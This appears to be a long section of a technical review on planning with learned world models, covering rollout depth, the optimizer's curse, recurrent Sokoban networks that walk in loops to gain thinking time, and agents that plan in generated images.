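Deeper rollouts predict more distant consequences, but less accurately, so performance often peaks at a moderate depth. *HaM-World* (2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, by varying the planning depth while keeping the world model the same. The best depth was between 6 and 14 on every task. At depth 20, the agent's score on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the standard depth of six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. A web agent discussed in a later section did best at depth one.

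Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why a less accurate model favours a shorter horizon, even when computation is not a constraint. They consider an agent that estimates a model from limited data and then follows the policy, a rule assigning an action to every state, that would be best if the model were exactly right. With the shortest possible horizon, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards, errors in the model's predictions about what follows cannot affect its choice. As the horizon grows, those predictions start to matter, and more policies could turn out to be the best one. In an environment with ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and the number that could turn out best rises from one at a short enough horizon to at least 256 at a long enough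 one. The more candidates there are, the greater the risk that one looks best only because of accidents in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they too avoid it by restricting the set of candidates when data are scarce.

Jiang and colleagues express the horizon through γ, the discount factor on later rewards. The horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to ten steps and γ = 0.99 to a hundred. If γ₀ is the discount factor that really applies and γ the one the agent plans with, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent loses no more than

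(γ₀ − γ)*R* / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2*R* / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2*SA*Π/δ) / 2*m*)

compared with the best possible policy. *R* is the largest reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of candidate policies at that horizon, and *m* is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term is the price of ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the price of relying on an estimated model. It shrinks as data accumulate but grows steeply with the horizon: going from ten steps to a hundred multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. The total is usually lowest somewhere in between, and the best γ rises with *m*.

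Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, where the true γ₀ was 0.99. When the agent had 5 to 50 short recordings to learn from, the best γ for planning averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead instead of a hundred. The best γ rose with more recordings. A developer can choose the horizon by building one model from part of the data and testing the resulting policies on a model built from the rest. This did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at every amount of data.

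The best depth also depends on the number of rollouts. In another experiment, the agent used Monte Carlo tree search with an accurate simulator of RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. A moderate depth worked best with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and that depth increased with the number of rollouts. A small number of deep rollouts covers so little of the tree that the agent is again choosing from scarce data, even though each prediction is accurate. An agent with a fixed number of model calls should therefore not use them all for depth.

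These results concern average reward, but short horizons are a particular problem when actions are irreversible. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) analyses a planner that looks *k* steps ahead and counts everything later as zero. In the worst case, where the decisive rewards lie just beyond step *k*, its shortfall grows in proportion to *H*/(*k* + 1), where *H* is the length of the task. Planning again after each real step corrects most mistakes on a control task, but it cannot undo a deadlock that the last step created. The depth with the highest average reward may therefore be too shallow to avoid deadlocks that develop slowly, unless the agent has learned to recognise them early.

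### Choosing the best of many predictions

Prediction errors make rollouts less informative, and they do more damage when an agent compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. The plan with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be one the model has overrated, so its real result will tend to fall short. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, because choosing the highest one introduces a bias.

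If three options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The gap is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then usually wins on its merits. According to the corrected figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) gave in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it is 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. (The original paper had put the first of these at only 0.22.)

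The gap also grows with the number of plans compared. Among equally good plans, the best-looking of five is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, the best-looking of 100 by 2.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2. A planner that searches more will therefore predict better results even if none of the plans it finds is better. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) applies this analysis to planners that use image-predicting world models. A larger search finds better plans when prediction errors are small, but when they are large, it mainly improves the predicted score of the chosen plan.

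Experiments with simulated robots show that searching harder can make behaviour worse. The planner in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) scored possible movements with a network trained on human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true score on all but one task. With a perfect scorer, it maintained or improved the result on all but one. The scorer trained on 300 human judgements went wrong fastest. These errors came from estimating how good an outcome is rather than predicting what would happen, but a planner that selects the highest score is exposed to both kinds.

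This effect is especially likely to favor dangerous plans. Suppose an agent compares a safe route with ten risky shortcuts, each of which looks better than the safe route if the model misses its danger. If the model misses one danger in five, as in the earlier worked example, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is 89%, and the agent will then choose a shortcut that leads to ruin. With only one shortcut, the chance would be 20%. The share of dangers that simulation catches, *q* in the decision rule, therefore depends on both the number of plans the agent compares and the quality of its model.

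Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the agent would have expected beforehand, and moving less reliable estimates further. If the true values of plans vary about as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway back to the average. When all the estimates are equally unreliable, this corrects the agent's expectations but leaves the same plan ranked first. The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others, for instance because they come from deeper rollouts or unfamiliar states. A plan with a very high estimate from a long simulation may then rank below one with a lower but more reliable estimate.

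Optimistic predictions can have other causes. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner predicted more reward than it received, by 2.1 to 2.2 points at a depth of 10 and 2.4 to 2.6 at a depth of 30. The gap was nearly the same for all planners, and the paper attributes it to a value estimate that is biased towards optimism by design.

### Plans that worked only inside the model

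The Diplomacy study includes both kinds of optimism. In its main planning test, DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for the agent and its six opponents. The agent succeeded if, after ten rounds, it held at least as many supply centres (territories that players compete for) as at the start. It succeeded from 65% of 500 starting positions when it played in the game engine, which applies the real rules. Ni and colleagues then had the agent play from the same positions with a language model in place of the engine, recorded its orders, and replayed them in the engine.

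| World model | Orders it received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | agent's only | 83% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | agent's only | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Luna | agent's only | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-6-Sol | agent's only | 84% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | all players' | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | all players' | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-6-Luna | all players' | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-6-Sol | all players' | 41% | 41% |

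A real player never knows the other players' orders in advance, so the upper half of the table is the realistic case. There, three of the four models overestimated how successful the agent would have been in the actual game, and all four greatly overestimated the quality of the recorded plans. The optimizer's curse cannot explain the difference, because the agent did not choose among plans in this test. The models had to predict what the opponents would do, and the simulated opponents apparently resisted less than the real ones.

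Even when the models received everyone's orders, the replayed plans did worse than the 65% the agent achieved in the engine, probably because of the build-up of errors described above. By the later rounds, the agent was writing orders for a board that no longer matched the real one, and the engine discarded any that had become illegal. GPT-6-Luna scored only 18% because it often produced invalid boards, which counted as failures. Replaying ten rounds of orders without looking at the board is also a severe test, and an agent that planned again each round would lose less to these errors.

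In a second test, the agent generated up to ten sets of orders in each round of movement, had the language model predict the board after each, and chose the set with the best predicted board. Having more options helped when the model received all players' orders. With ten options and a model trained on 320,000 examples, the agent did almost as well as when it used the engine to compare them. The agent gained almost nothing from more options when the model received only the agent's orders.

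A separate check suggests that prediction errors explain this result. The researchers changed the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the resulting board. The two Qwen models still predicted a different board in 33% and 29% of these cases when they were given the other players' orders, and in 52% and 60% when they were not. Many of the predicted differences between options were therefore noise, so picking the option with the best prediction partly meant picking the one with the most favourable error. As the researchers increased the number of options to 32, the predicted gain from the agent's choice kept growing, but the real gain did not.

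## Recurrent networks that delay an irreversible move

The I2A simulates just as much before a harmless step as before a risky push. To avoid that waste, an agent needs a way to decide when more computation is worthwhile.

Some researchers have built the choice of how long to compute into the network. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016), a recurrent network can process the same input several times before it answers. It outputs a halting score after each pass and stops once the scores add up to about 1. Training penalizes the network for extra passes. Graves notes that the designer has to set the size of this penalty by hand and that the network's behaviour is quite sensitive to it. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), which applies the method to networks that process images, calls the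 penalty a "ponder cost".

*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with a separate metacontroller that selects which computations to run and how many, much as in the older research on the value of computation. One module proposes an action, and a world model predicts its consequences. The agent can then refine the proposal and simulate again before it acts.

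The recurrent Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues built in 2019 learned to delay its first push when its plan was not ready, although it has no halting score or metacontroller.

### Ticks and thinking steps

Guez and colleagues call their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that keeps a separate memory for each square of the board and updates it with small filters covering that square and its neighbours. The main version of the DRC stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times on the same image for every real step. Each run is called a *tick*. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, so information can pass through nine layers of computation before the network chooses a move. The memory also carries over to the next real step, so the network can continue a computation instead of starting again.

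The recurrent network that solved 99% of test levels has no explicit world model and learned only from the game's rewards. Going from four boxes to seven lowered its success rate by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 34 for the I2A.

The network runs for a fixed three ticks per real step, but an experimenter can add more. In a *thinking step*, the experimenter gives the network the same image again and ignores the move it chooses, so the board does not change. Guez and colleagues gave trained networks up to ten of these steps at the start of each level. On medium-difficulty levels, chosen by removing those that an earlier agent could solve, the success rate rose by about five percentage points. A recurrent network without a separate memory for each square did not improve.

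Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI studied this effect in more detail in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They trained their own copy of the network for two billion real steps. It solved about 77% of medium-difficulty levels without thinking steps. Adding six thinking steps raised this by 4.7 percentage points, preventing about a fifth of the failures. On a 50-move level, six thinking steps increase the network's computation by 12% and use no real steps.

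Much of the benefit came from avoiding early mistakes. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the unaided network put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, the unaided network first pushed a box one square to the right. When it then tried to push a second box to its target, it blocked the only path for a third, making the level unsolvable. With thinking steps, the network moved the second box first and left room for the third.

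More thinking time did not always help. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. The network solved one level with 0 to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more, and on another level, six steps led it to a longer solution. A likely reason is that the network seldom received the same image many times in a row during training, so a long wait may put its memory into an unfamiliar state.

### Reading and changing the plan

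Taufeeque and colleagues used *probes* to find out what changes during a thinking step. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact from a network's internal state. Their main probe reads the memory for one square and predicts whether the player will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Applied to every square, it gives a map of the boxes' predicted routes. On hard levels the probe scored 86 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed pushes and false ones. It predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance. During thinking steps, the predicted routes became longer and matched the later moves more closely.

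A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's state, making the smallest change that would raise the probe's output for a chosen direction to a set level. The box then went that way in 49% of about 24,000 cases. The edits seemed to work only when they did not lead to an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target lay elsewhere. The success rate rose to 83% in a second test, which counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three other directions without causing such a deadlock. Some of that increase comes from having three attempts. Edits to the player's own planned route succeeded much less often, at 7% and 21% on the two tests, so the plan appears to consist mainly of box moves.

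*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes similar edits on simpler, handmade levels, each with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Edits to the network's last layer made it walk the long way round in 99% of levels and push a box the long way round in 81%, compared with 28% and 4% for random edits of similar size. The paper also reports that, during the first 50 million training steps, thinking steps began to help reliably only once the probes could read the network's plans well. This fits the idea that extra time helps by improving the plan.

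### Walking in circles to gain time

In ordinary play the network gets no thinking steps, and this version of Sokoban has no action for standing still. The network gains time by *pacing*, which means walking in a loop without touching a box. The loop leaves the board unchanged, but the network runs three more ticks for every step. Because of the step penalty, a loop lowers the score unless it leads to better moves later.

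Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five steps, when the plan was still forming and one bad push could lose the level. To see whether plans improved during loops, they compared each step of a loop with a step at the same point in another level, where the network was not pacing. On hard levels, plans scored 51 at the start of a loop and 68 at the matching steps elsewhere. Plans then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 otherwise, and grew by 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4.

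This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because a poor plan has more room to improve wherever the player walks. Experiments that gave the network time to think without moving provide stronger evidence. Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues also interrupted the network just before a loop and gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the loop. Half of the training levels can be solved in 30 steps or fewer. In the levels where the moves matched, the walking evidently did nothing beyond giving the network time to think.

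They also retrained the network with an extra action that does nothing. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the version. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more often the network waited instead of walking in a loop, while the total number of waiting and looping steps stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests that most loops are not accidents, because the penalty for waiting should not affect accidental loops. Some loops remained even when the penalty was low, so a small share of them probably are accidents. The retrained networks solved between 60% and 70% of levels.

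By pacing, the agent takes steps it can undo to get more computation before a push it cannot undo. A four-step loop loses 0.4 points, which is much less than the agent loses by failing the level. If it could have finished by step 50, failing loses the 10-point bonus, at least 1 point for a box that never reaches a target, and another 7 points in step penalties until the level ends at step 120. The total is at least 18 points, so the loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a little over two percentage points. During training, the loop had to raise it by more than this, because the training method counted each reward 3% less for every step of delay.

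The game's step penalty thus serves the same purpose as the penalty that Graves had to set by hand. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not find an internal signal corresponding to a halting score. A probe for whether the network was in a loop scored only 31 out of 100, compared with 13 for always answering yes. Perhaps the network has no separate stopping rule, and the player wanders until one of the planned pushes becomes definite enough to determine the next move.

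Pacing also depends on features of Sokoban that many tasks lack. The board does not change while the player walks, and there is usually somewhere safe to walk. The network must also be able to keep what it has computed. A ResNet without memory, which Taufeeque and colleagues tested as well, contained a readable plan but worked it out afresh at every step, so waiting could not improve it. And once the recurrent network has trapped a box, it often walks in circles until time runs out, when no amount of computation can help. (Taufeeque and colleagues left these late loops out of the retraining comparison.)

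### Whether the network searches

Researchers have disagreed about how the plan improves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* describes a process that strongly resembles a search from both ends. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. In some levels the network first forms an obvious but blocked route, then replaces it with a longer one. The evidence for this description is a set of examples, which show that plans change but not what causes the change.

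Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, under which an agent must generate several possible plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network represented several plans at once, and no probe could recover a value for each plan. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan instead of choosing among many. The comparison with A* is weak evidence, since a network could search in a different order and need more steps on different levels.

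A year later, several of the same researchers traced the mechanism in the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They could read much of the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%.

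The filters that connect these channels contain part of a world model. If a box on one square is going to move right, a filter raises the "right" channel on the next square, where the push would take the box. Other filters extend routes backward from the targets, and a third group lets routes turn corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a route and cancel its last few steps, so that another route can grow. Where two routes lead away from the same box, the channels for their directions suppress each other until only one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within two steps only the slightly stronger one remained. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

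The network therefore holds competing partial plans and selects among them, which the earlier analysis had not been able to show. The selection is cruder than in a textbook search. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will lead to, because targets reinforce a route and obstacles weaken it. But the numbers don't include the penalty for each step. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Whether this process counts as search depends partly on the definition, since the network compares routes by their strength and not by a predicted score.

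This mechanism also suggests why an early push is dangerous. A route grows by only a few squares per tick, and if it runs into an obstacle at the far end, the negative signal needs more ticks to travel back to the box. Until then, the push can look good. Six thinking steps provide 18 extra ticks, which is often enough for the signal to arrive before the player moves the box.

Extra ticks cannot correct every error. In one small level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It also struggles with very long routes. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to boards larger than the 10 by 10 grids it was trained on and tested it on zigzag corridors. It solved them up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps they allowed. In the follow-up, they multiplied the strength of the route-extending filters by 1.4, and the network could then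 solve a 40 by 40 level. This suggests that the signals had been too weak to sustain a long route.

Explicit tree search can still find solutions that the network misses, but it takes much longer. On the hardest set of levels, a nine-layer version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. Guez and colleagues also ran a tree search that used a smaller version of the network to suggest moves, which solved 94% but took ten hours.

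### Simulation as an action

The agent in *Thinker* learns how to use an explicit world model. Chung and colleagues treat each use of the model as one of the agent's actions. Before every real step, the agent takes 19 simulated steps. At each one, it chooses a move to simulate and whether to return to the real position. The system also returns it there once a rollout reaches depth five. The agent receives a running summary of the results, including the average and best predicted return for each first move and how often it has tried that move. It then chooses a real move. Only real steps earn reward, so the agent learns to simulate whatever helps it play better, whereas the I2A has to simulate every action.

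The agents learned to search differently from the usual algorithms, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which normally returns to the real position after adding a single new state to the tree. They tended to follow one plan for several steps and abandon it when the predicted return fell. The choice of what to simulate was essential, as performance dropped sharply when Chung and colleagues replaced the simulated moves with random ones. Doubling the maximum depth to ten slowed learning at first and hardly changed the final result.

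Thinker needs fewer real steps in training than the recurrent network but more computation. It solved 88% of levels after 20 million real steps and 95% after 50 million, compared with 80% and 93% for the network of Guez and colleagues. On the same workstation, training took about seven days for Thinker and two for the recurrent network. A simpler version of Thinker, which performed about as well, took three days. The recurrent network seems the better choice for a Sokoban program, because real steps in training are very easy to collect. Thinker's advantage would matter more to an agent whose experience is scarce or hard to collect.

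Thinker learns what to simulate but not how long to simulate. It uses the same number of simulated steps however much is at stake, which Chung and colleagues list as a limitation. Agents trained with only nine simulated steps per real step did about as well, so about half of the computation was unnecessary on average, though we cannot tell from the averages whether a few difficult positions needed all of it.

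## An agent that plans in generated images with few real observations

Thinker sees the real position after every move. *Train An Imaginative Agent*, published in October 2026, introduces Agima, an agent that can make several moves before it looks at the real board again. Until then, it relies on images it has generated of where its moves should lead. The researchers varied how often Agima saw the real board, so their results measure fairly directly how much real feedback simulation can replace.

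### How the agent works from its own pictures

Agima is a further-trained version of BAGEL, a freely available *unified multimodal model* (a single network that can read and produce both text and images). The agent receives a picture of the board and writes a move. It then draws the board as it should look after that move and chooses the next move from the drawing. The same network proposes the actions and predicts their results, whereas the I2A had a separate network for each.

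The agent plans K moves, carries them out, and then receives a new real picture. At K = 1, it sees the real board after every move. At K = 5, it plans five moves from one real picture and the images it generates. At K = ∞, it sees only the starting position and has to plan the whole solution, including when to stop. A larger K means the agent takes more real steps between real pictures, but it doesn't change how many steps a solution takes.

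The researchers first trained Agima to reproduce a Sokoban solver's solutions to 7 by 7 levels with two boxes, including both the moves and the pictures that followed them. Training used 40,000 examples, and the solutions averaged ten moves, so the agent learned from about 400,000 moves at most. The I2A needed hundreds of millions of real steps, but it had no solver to copy and no earlier training on text and images.

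### Success with fewer observations

The main Sokoban test used four-box levels, which Agima had never encountered in training. For comparison, the researchers trained a version that writes K moves in a row without drawing anything.

| K | Real observations in a 20-move solution | Success with pictures | Success with moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 47% | – |
| 3 | 7 | 53% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 2% |
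| 10 | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| ∞ | 1 | 19% | 0% |

At K = 1, a generated image comes too late to affect the move, so 47% is effectively a reactive agent's score. With images, the agent did at least as well at K = 3 with about a third of the observations, and at K = 5 it kept about 85% of its success with a fifth of them. Without images, it had already lost most of its success at K = 3, so the images clearly made up for much of the missing feedback. At K = 10 and beyond, they no longer did so reliably.

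Success does not fall steadily as K rises, probably in part because of chance. The researchers do not say how many levels they used in this test. If they used 100, as in their other Sokoban tests, chance could easily explain the difference between 47% and 53%, or between 15% and 19%.

If the advantage at K = 3 is real, it may arise because planning three moves together keeps the agent on one plan, while at K = 1 it has more opportunities to switch. The advantage does not come from foreseeing mistakes, because in this form of planning the agent carries out every move it writes, so a drawing can influence only the moves after it. The scores at K = 10 and K = ∞ may be similar because about half of the training solutions took ten moves or fewer, which made many of the training examples for the two settings practically the same.

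The drop from 40% to 15% between K = 5 and K = 10 is too large to be due to chance. Errors build up along a rollout, and a new real image removes them. The longer plans also went beyond the agent's training, in which no solution took more than 19 moves.

BAGEL's pictures also deteriorate in long sequences, which may matter at K = ∞. In *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had it illustrate stories with 40 pictures each. Quality collapsed after 20 to 25 pictures, regardless of resolution. At a length of about 150,000 tokens (the units of text and image the model processes), a sequence of 17 large pictures still looked good, while one of 30 smaller pictures had completely deteriorated. They attribute the collapse to interference from earlier pictures, which attract the model's attention even when irrelevant. Their remedy is to remove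 the irrelevant pictures from the model's memory.

Agima takes around 20 moves to solve a four-box level, so at K = ∞ it comes close to this limit. But storybook scenes differ greatly from small game boards, and the limit would not explain the poor result at K = 10 if the agent starts afresh from each real picture. Agima's developers used a similar remedy in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped object into place and the model draws each new picture using detailed image data from only the most recent one.

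### Replacing the pictures

To find out how the agent uses its generated images, the researchers replaced them at K = 5. Success in Sokoban fell to zero when they used copies of the latest real image, and nearly to zero when they used blank images. The agent evidently works out its next move from the generated image and cannot keep track of the board without it.

The opposite test gave the agent the true result of each move in place of its drawing. Success in Sokoban rose by only three points, to 43%, so most of the remaining failures must come from choosing bad moves. A better world model would hardly help the agent at this value of K.

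In Pacman, replacing the generated images with true ones raised success by 44 points. The agent has to collect all the food while a ghost chases it. The ghost follows a fixed rule, so a good enough model could predict its path, but that path depends on every move the player makes. If the agent draws the ghost one square away from its true position, the agent may plan a route straight into the ghost. In Sokoban, a box moves only when the player pushes it, so a small error can ruin the plan in fewer ways. How much an imperfect world model hurts performance therefore depends heavily on the environment, even for agents of the same design.

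In Sokoban, replacing the agent's generated images with true ones adds only three points at K = 5, so the generated images must be good enough almost all of the time over five moves. If they stayed that good, planning ten moves should work nearly as well. The much lower score at K = 10 suggests that the images get worse as the rollout continues, or that the agent handles long plans badly for some other reason. Testing true images at K = 10 would separate the two explanations.

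Models without this training use pictures much less effectively. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, tested BAGEL and other models on six kinds of puzzle. On easy Sokoban levels, BAGEL solved none by reasoning in text, 13% when it drew the board after each move, and 20% when it received the true board instead. These scores were inflated because the procedure revealed the length of the shortest solution. When Zhu and colleagues corrected this, BAGEL's success rate with its own drawings fell to zero.

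A stronger model can benefit from accurate pictures without special training. When GPT-5.4 received a copy of the Sokoban board with a grid and coordinates added, its success on easy levels rose from 40% to 90%. BAGEL's success rate stayed at zero with the same help.

A plausible but wrong picture can be worse than none. In one maze test, Qwen3.6-Plus, a model that reads images, solved 70% of easy mazes by reasoning in text. Adding an image of random noise reduced this to 60%, and adding a picture of a different maze reduced it to 15%. With a correct picture that included a grid and coordinates, it solved every maze. The model could apparently ignore noise but not a believable picture of the wrong maze, and most errors in a good world model are believable.

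### Branches and comparisons between plans

The results so far come from *linear rollouts*, in which the agent follows a single plan and generates an image of the result of each move. This compensates for missing observations but does not let the agent reject a push. Agima also learned two other ways to use these images.

In *counterfactual branching*, the agent pauses its main plan, draws the result of a different move, judges it and returns to the plan. To create training examples, a program found points in the solver's solutions where another legal push would make the level unsolvable by moving a box against a wall. It inserted up to three such pushes, each followed by a picture of the trapped box and a rejection. Every example therefore showed a mistaken alternative to a correct main plan.

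In *forward thinking*, the agent draws two complete plans from the same starting position, compares how they end and carries out the better one. In each training example, one plan was the solver's solution, and the other began with a different push and continued as well as possible from there. Both plans worked in 79% of the examples, and at least one led to a deadlock in the other 21%.

The tests used levels in which a legal and seemingly reasonable push can lose the game. The agent saw only the starting position, and each set contained 100 levels. On the "Deadlock" levels, where the harm becomes apparent only later, comparing whole plans raised success from 22% to 60% with two boxes and from 39% to 48% with three. On the "Structural Fork" levels, which offer several legal choices, some of them leading to dead ends, the results were mixed:

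| Boxes | Linear rollout | Branching | Comparing whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| 4 | 22% | 32% | 22% |

Each set has 100 levels, so the rise from 22% to 60% is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 34% to 39% could easily be due to chance. Even the ten-point gain from branching with four boxes is uncertain.

The extra training examples may also have helped in a way largely unrelated to comparing plans. The linear-rollout agent learned only from successful solutions, which included no images of a box trapped by a bad push. The other two versions were trained on such images too, and some of their advantage may come from recognizing lost positions better, just as the I2A's world model probably benefited from recordings of a player that made mistakes.

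Comparing plans helped most consistently in Pacman. The researchers built levels in which going for the nearer food first always ends in failure, although the ghost seems far enough away at the start. Going for the farther food first can succeed. They also tested two general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Grid and food items | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agima, moves only | Agima, linear rollout | Agima, comparing plans |
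|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 2 items | 16% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 40% |
| 8 × 8, 4 items | 19% | 1% | 0% | 22% | 54% |
| 8 × 8, 6 items | 6% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 41% |
| 8 × 8, 8 items | 8% | 1% | 0% | 16% | 37% |
| 10 × 10, 8 items | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, never scored above 1%. None of these general models had Agima's training on the game. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since, so the table is weak evidence of what the best general models can do now.

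These levels cannot fully show that the agent avoids the ghost by foreseeing it. The nearer food is always the wrong choice, so an agent that had learned to prefer the farther food would also do well. Adding levels where the nearer food is the right choice would rule this out. Only 3.6% of the Pacman training comparisons included a plan in which the player dies, so the agent had few examples of fatal routes to learn from.

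### What reinforcement learning changed

In the training described so far, the solver's solutions and a few fixed rules determined where the agent looked ahead. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to let the agent learn when looking ahead was worthwhile. The agent played three-box levels, planning each solution from the starting position alone, and received a reward only if it solved the level. It made eight attempts at each level, and training reinforced the choices in the attempts that did better than the average of the eight. The rewards acted on the text the agent wrote, including its moves and its decisions to branch, and did not directly train the drawings.

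After 200 rounds of this training, the branching agent's success rate on the three- and four-box Deadlock and Structural Fork levels rose from 30% to 50%. The agent that compares plans rose from 30% to 41%. Each figure covers 400 levels, so these gains are well beyond what chance would explain. The version that writes only moves improved from almost nothing to about 15% on its training levels but stayed near zero on the test levels.

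The branching agent learned to examine more alternatives, with the average rising from 1.70 to 1.89 per level. The change was larger on the Structural Fork levels. On those with four boxes, the share of levels where it examined at least three alternatives rose from 35% to 54%. It also placed more of its branches at critical points, where at least one available move would make the level unsolvable. The agent learned this only from whether it solved the level, because the reward did not include deadlocks or branching.

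It did this while the average number of simulated moves per level fell from 23.6 to 21.6, counting those in the main plan. Each branch is still only one move deep, so it can expose a deadlock only if the agent recognises the deadlock immediately after the push. The number of branches changed fairly little compared with the gain in success, which suggests that the agent also learned to propose better moves.

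The agent that compares plans changed more visibly. Before reinforcement learning, it drew a second plan on 79% of the test levels, usually after deciding at the start to compare plans. Afterwards, it drew one plan, judged the result, and drew another only if it expected the first to fail. It did so on 31% of levels, and sometimes drew a third plan, which it had never seen in training. Its simulated moves fell from 27.8 to 22.2 per level. Agima can draw another plan before it moves, without using real steps to gain planning time as the recurrent network did when it walked in circles.

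When the researchers carried out the rejected first plans anyway, between 95.5% and 100% of them failed, depending on the set. The agent now raised very few false alarms, but it still missed many failures. It drew no second plan on 277 of the 400 levels but solved only 164 levels, so at least 113 of those 277 first plans failed. It correctly rejected roughly 120 other bad plans, which means it detected at most about half of its failing first plans. Therefore *q*, the share of harmful choices that simulation exposes, was at most about one half. In one example from earlier in the training, the agent wrote that all the boxes would reach their targets in nine moves, and then failed the level.

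### What the pictures cost

The researchers count simulated and executed moves but do not report running time or computation. By their count, Agima simulates very little. After reinforcement learning, the branching agent made about 1.2 model calls per real step, compared with 25 for the I2A.

But one of Agima's model calls takes far more computation. BAGEL has about 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 7 billion at a time, and it draws a picture by refining random noise over many passes through the network. *Hyper-Bagel* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that BAGEL takes 132 passes to edit a picture, a task similar to drawing the next board in Agima. If Agima uses the same settings, the pictures for one level take about 2,850 passes.

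This computation could be reduced a great deal. Lu and colleagues trained a version of BAGEL that edits a picture in six passes and scores as well as the original on a standard image-editing test. At six passes per edit, a level would take about 130 passes. A one-pass version scored about 10% lower. The test used ordinary requests, such as removing a person from a photograph, so it does not show whether a faster model would still put every box on the right square.

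*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Uni-Plan, another planner built on BAGEL, and its timings allow a rough estimate for Agima. Uni-Plan proposes several actions, draws the result of each and continues from the most promising pictures. Each planning step used 8 to 64 pictures and took 6 to 22 seconds on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip. This is between a third of a second and just over a second per picture, including the time to propose and judge actions. At the same rates, Agima would need roughly 7 to 25 seconds for a level. It would probably be towards the slower end, because each of its pictures depends on the one before, while Uni-Plan can draw several at once.

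Uni-Plan's results also show that such a delay can improve success rates. On a task of rearranging blocks on a table, it took 137 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which wrote out a plan directly, took 3 seconds and succeeded 14% of the time. A version of GPT-5 that could write and run code did better than both without drawing, succeeding 90% of the time in 88 seconds.

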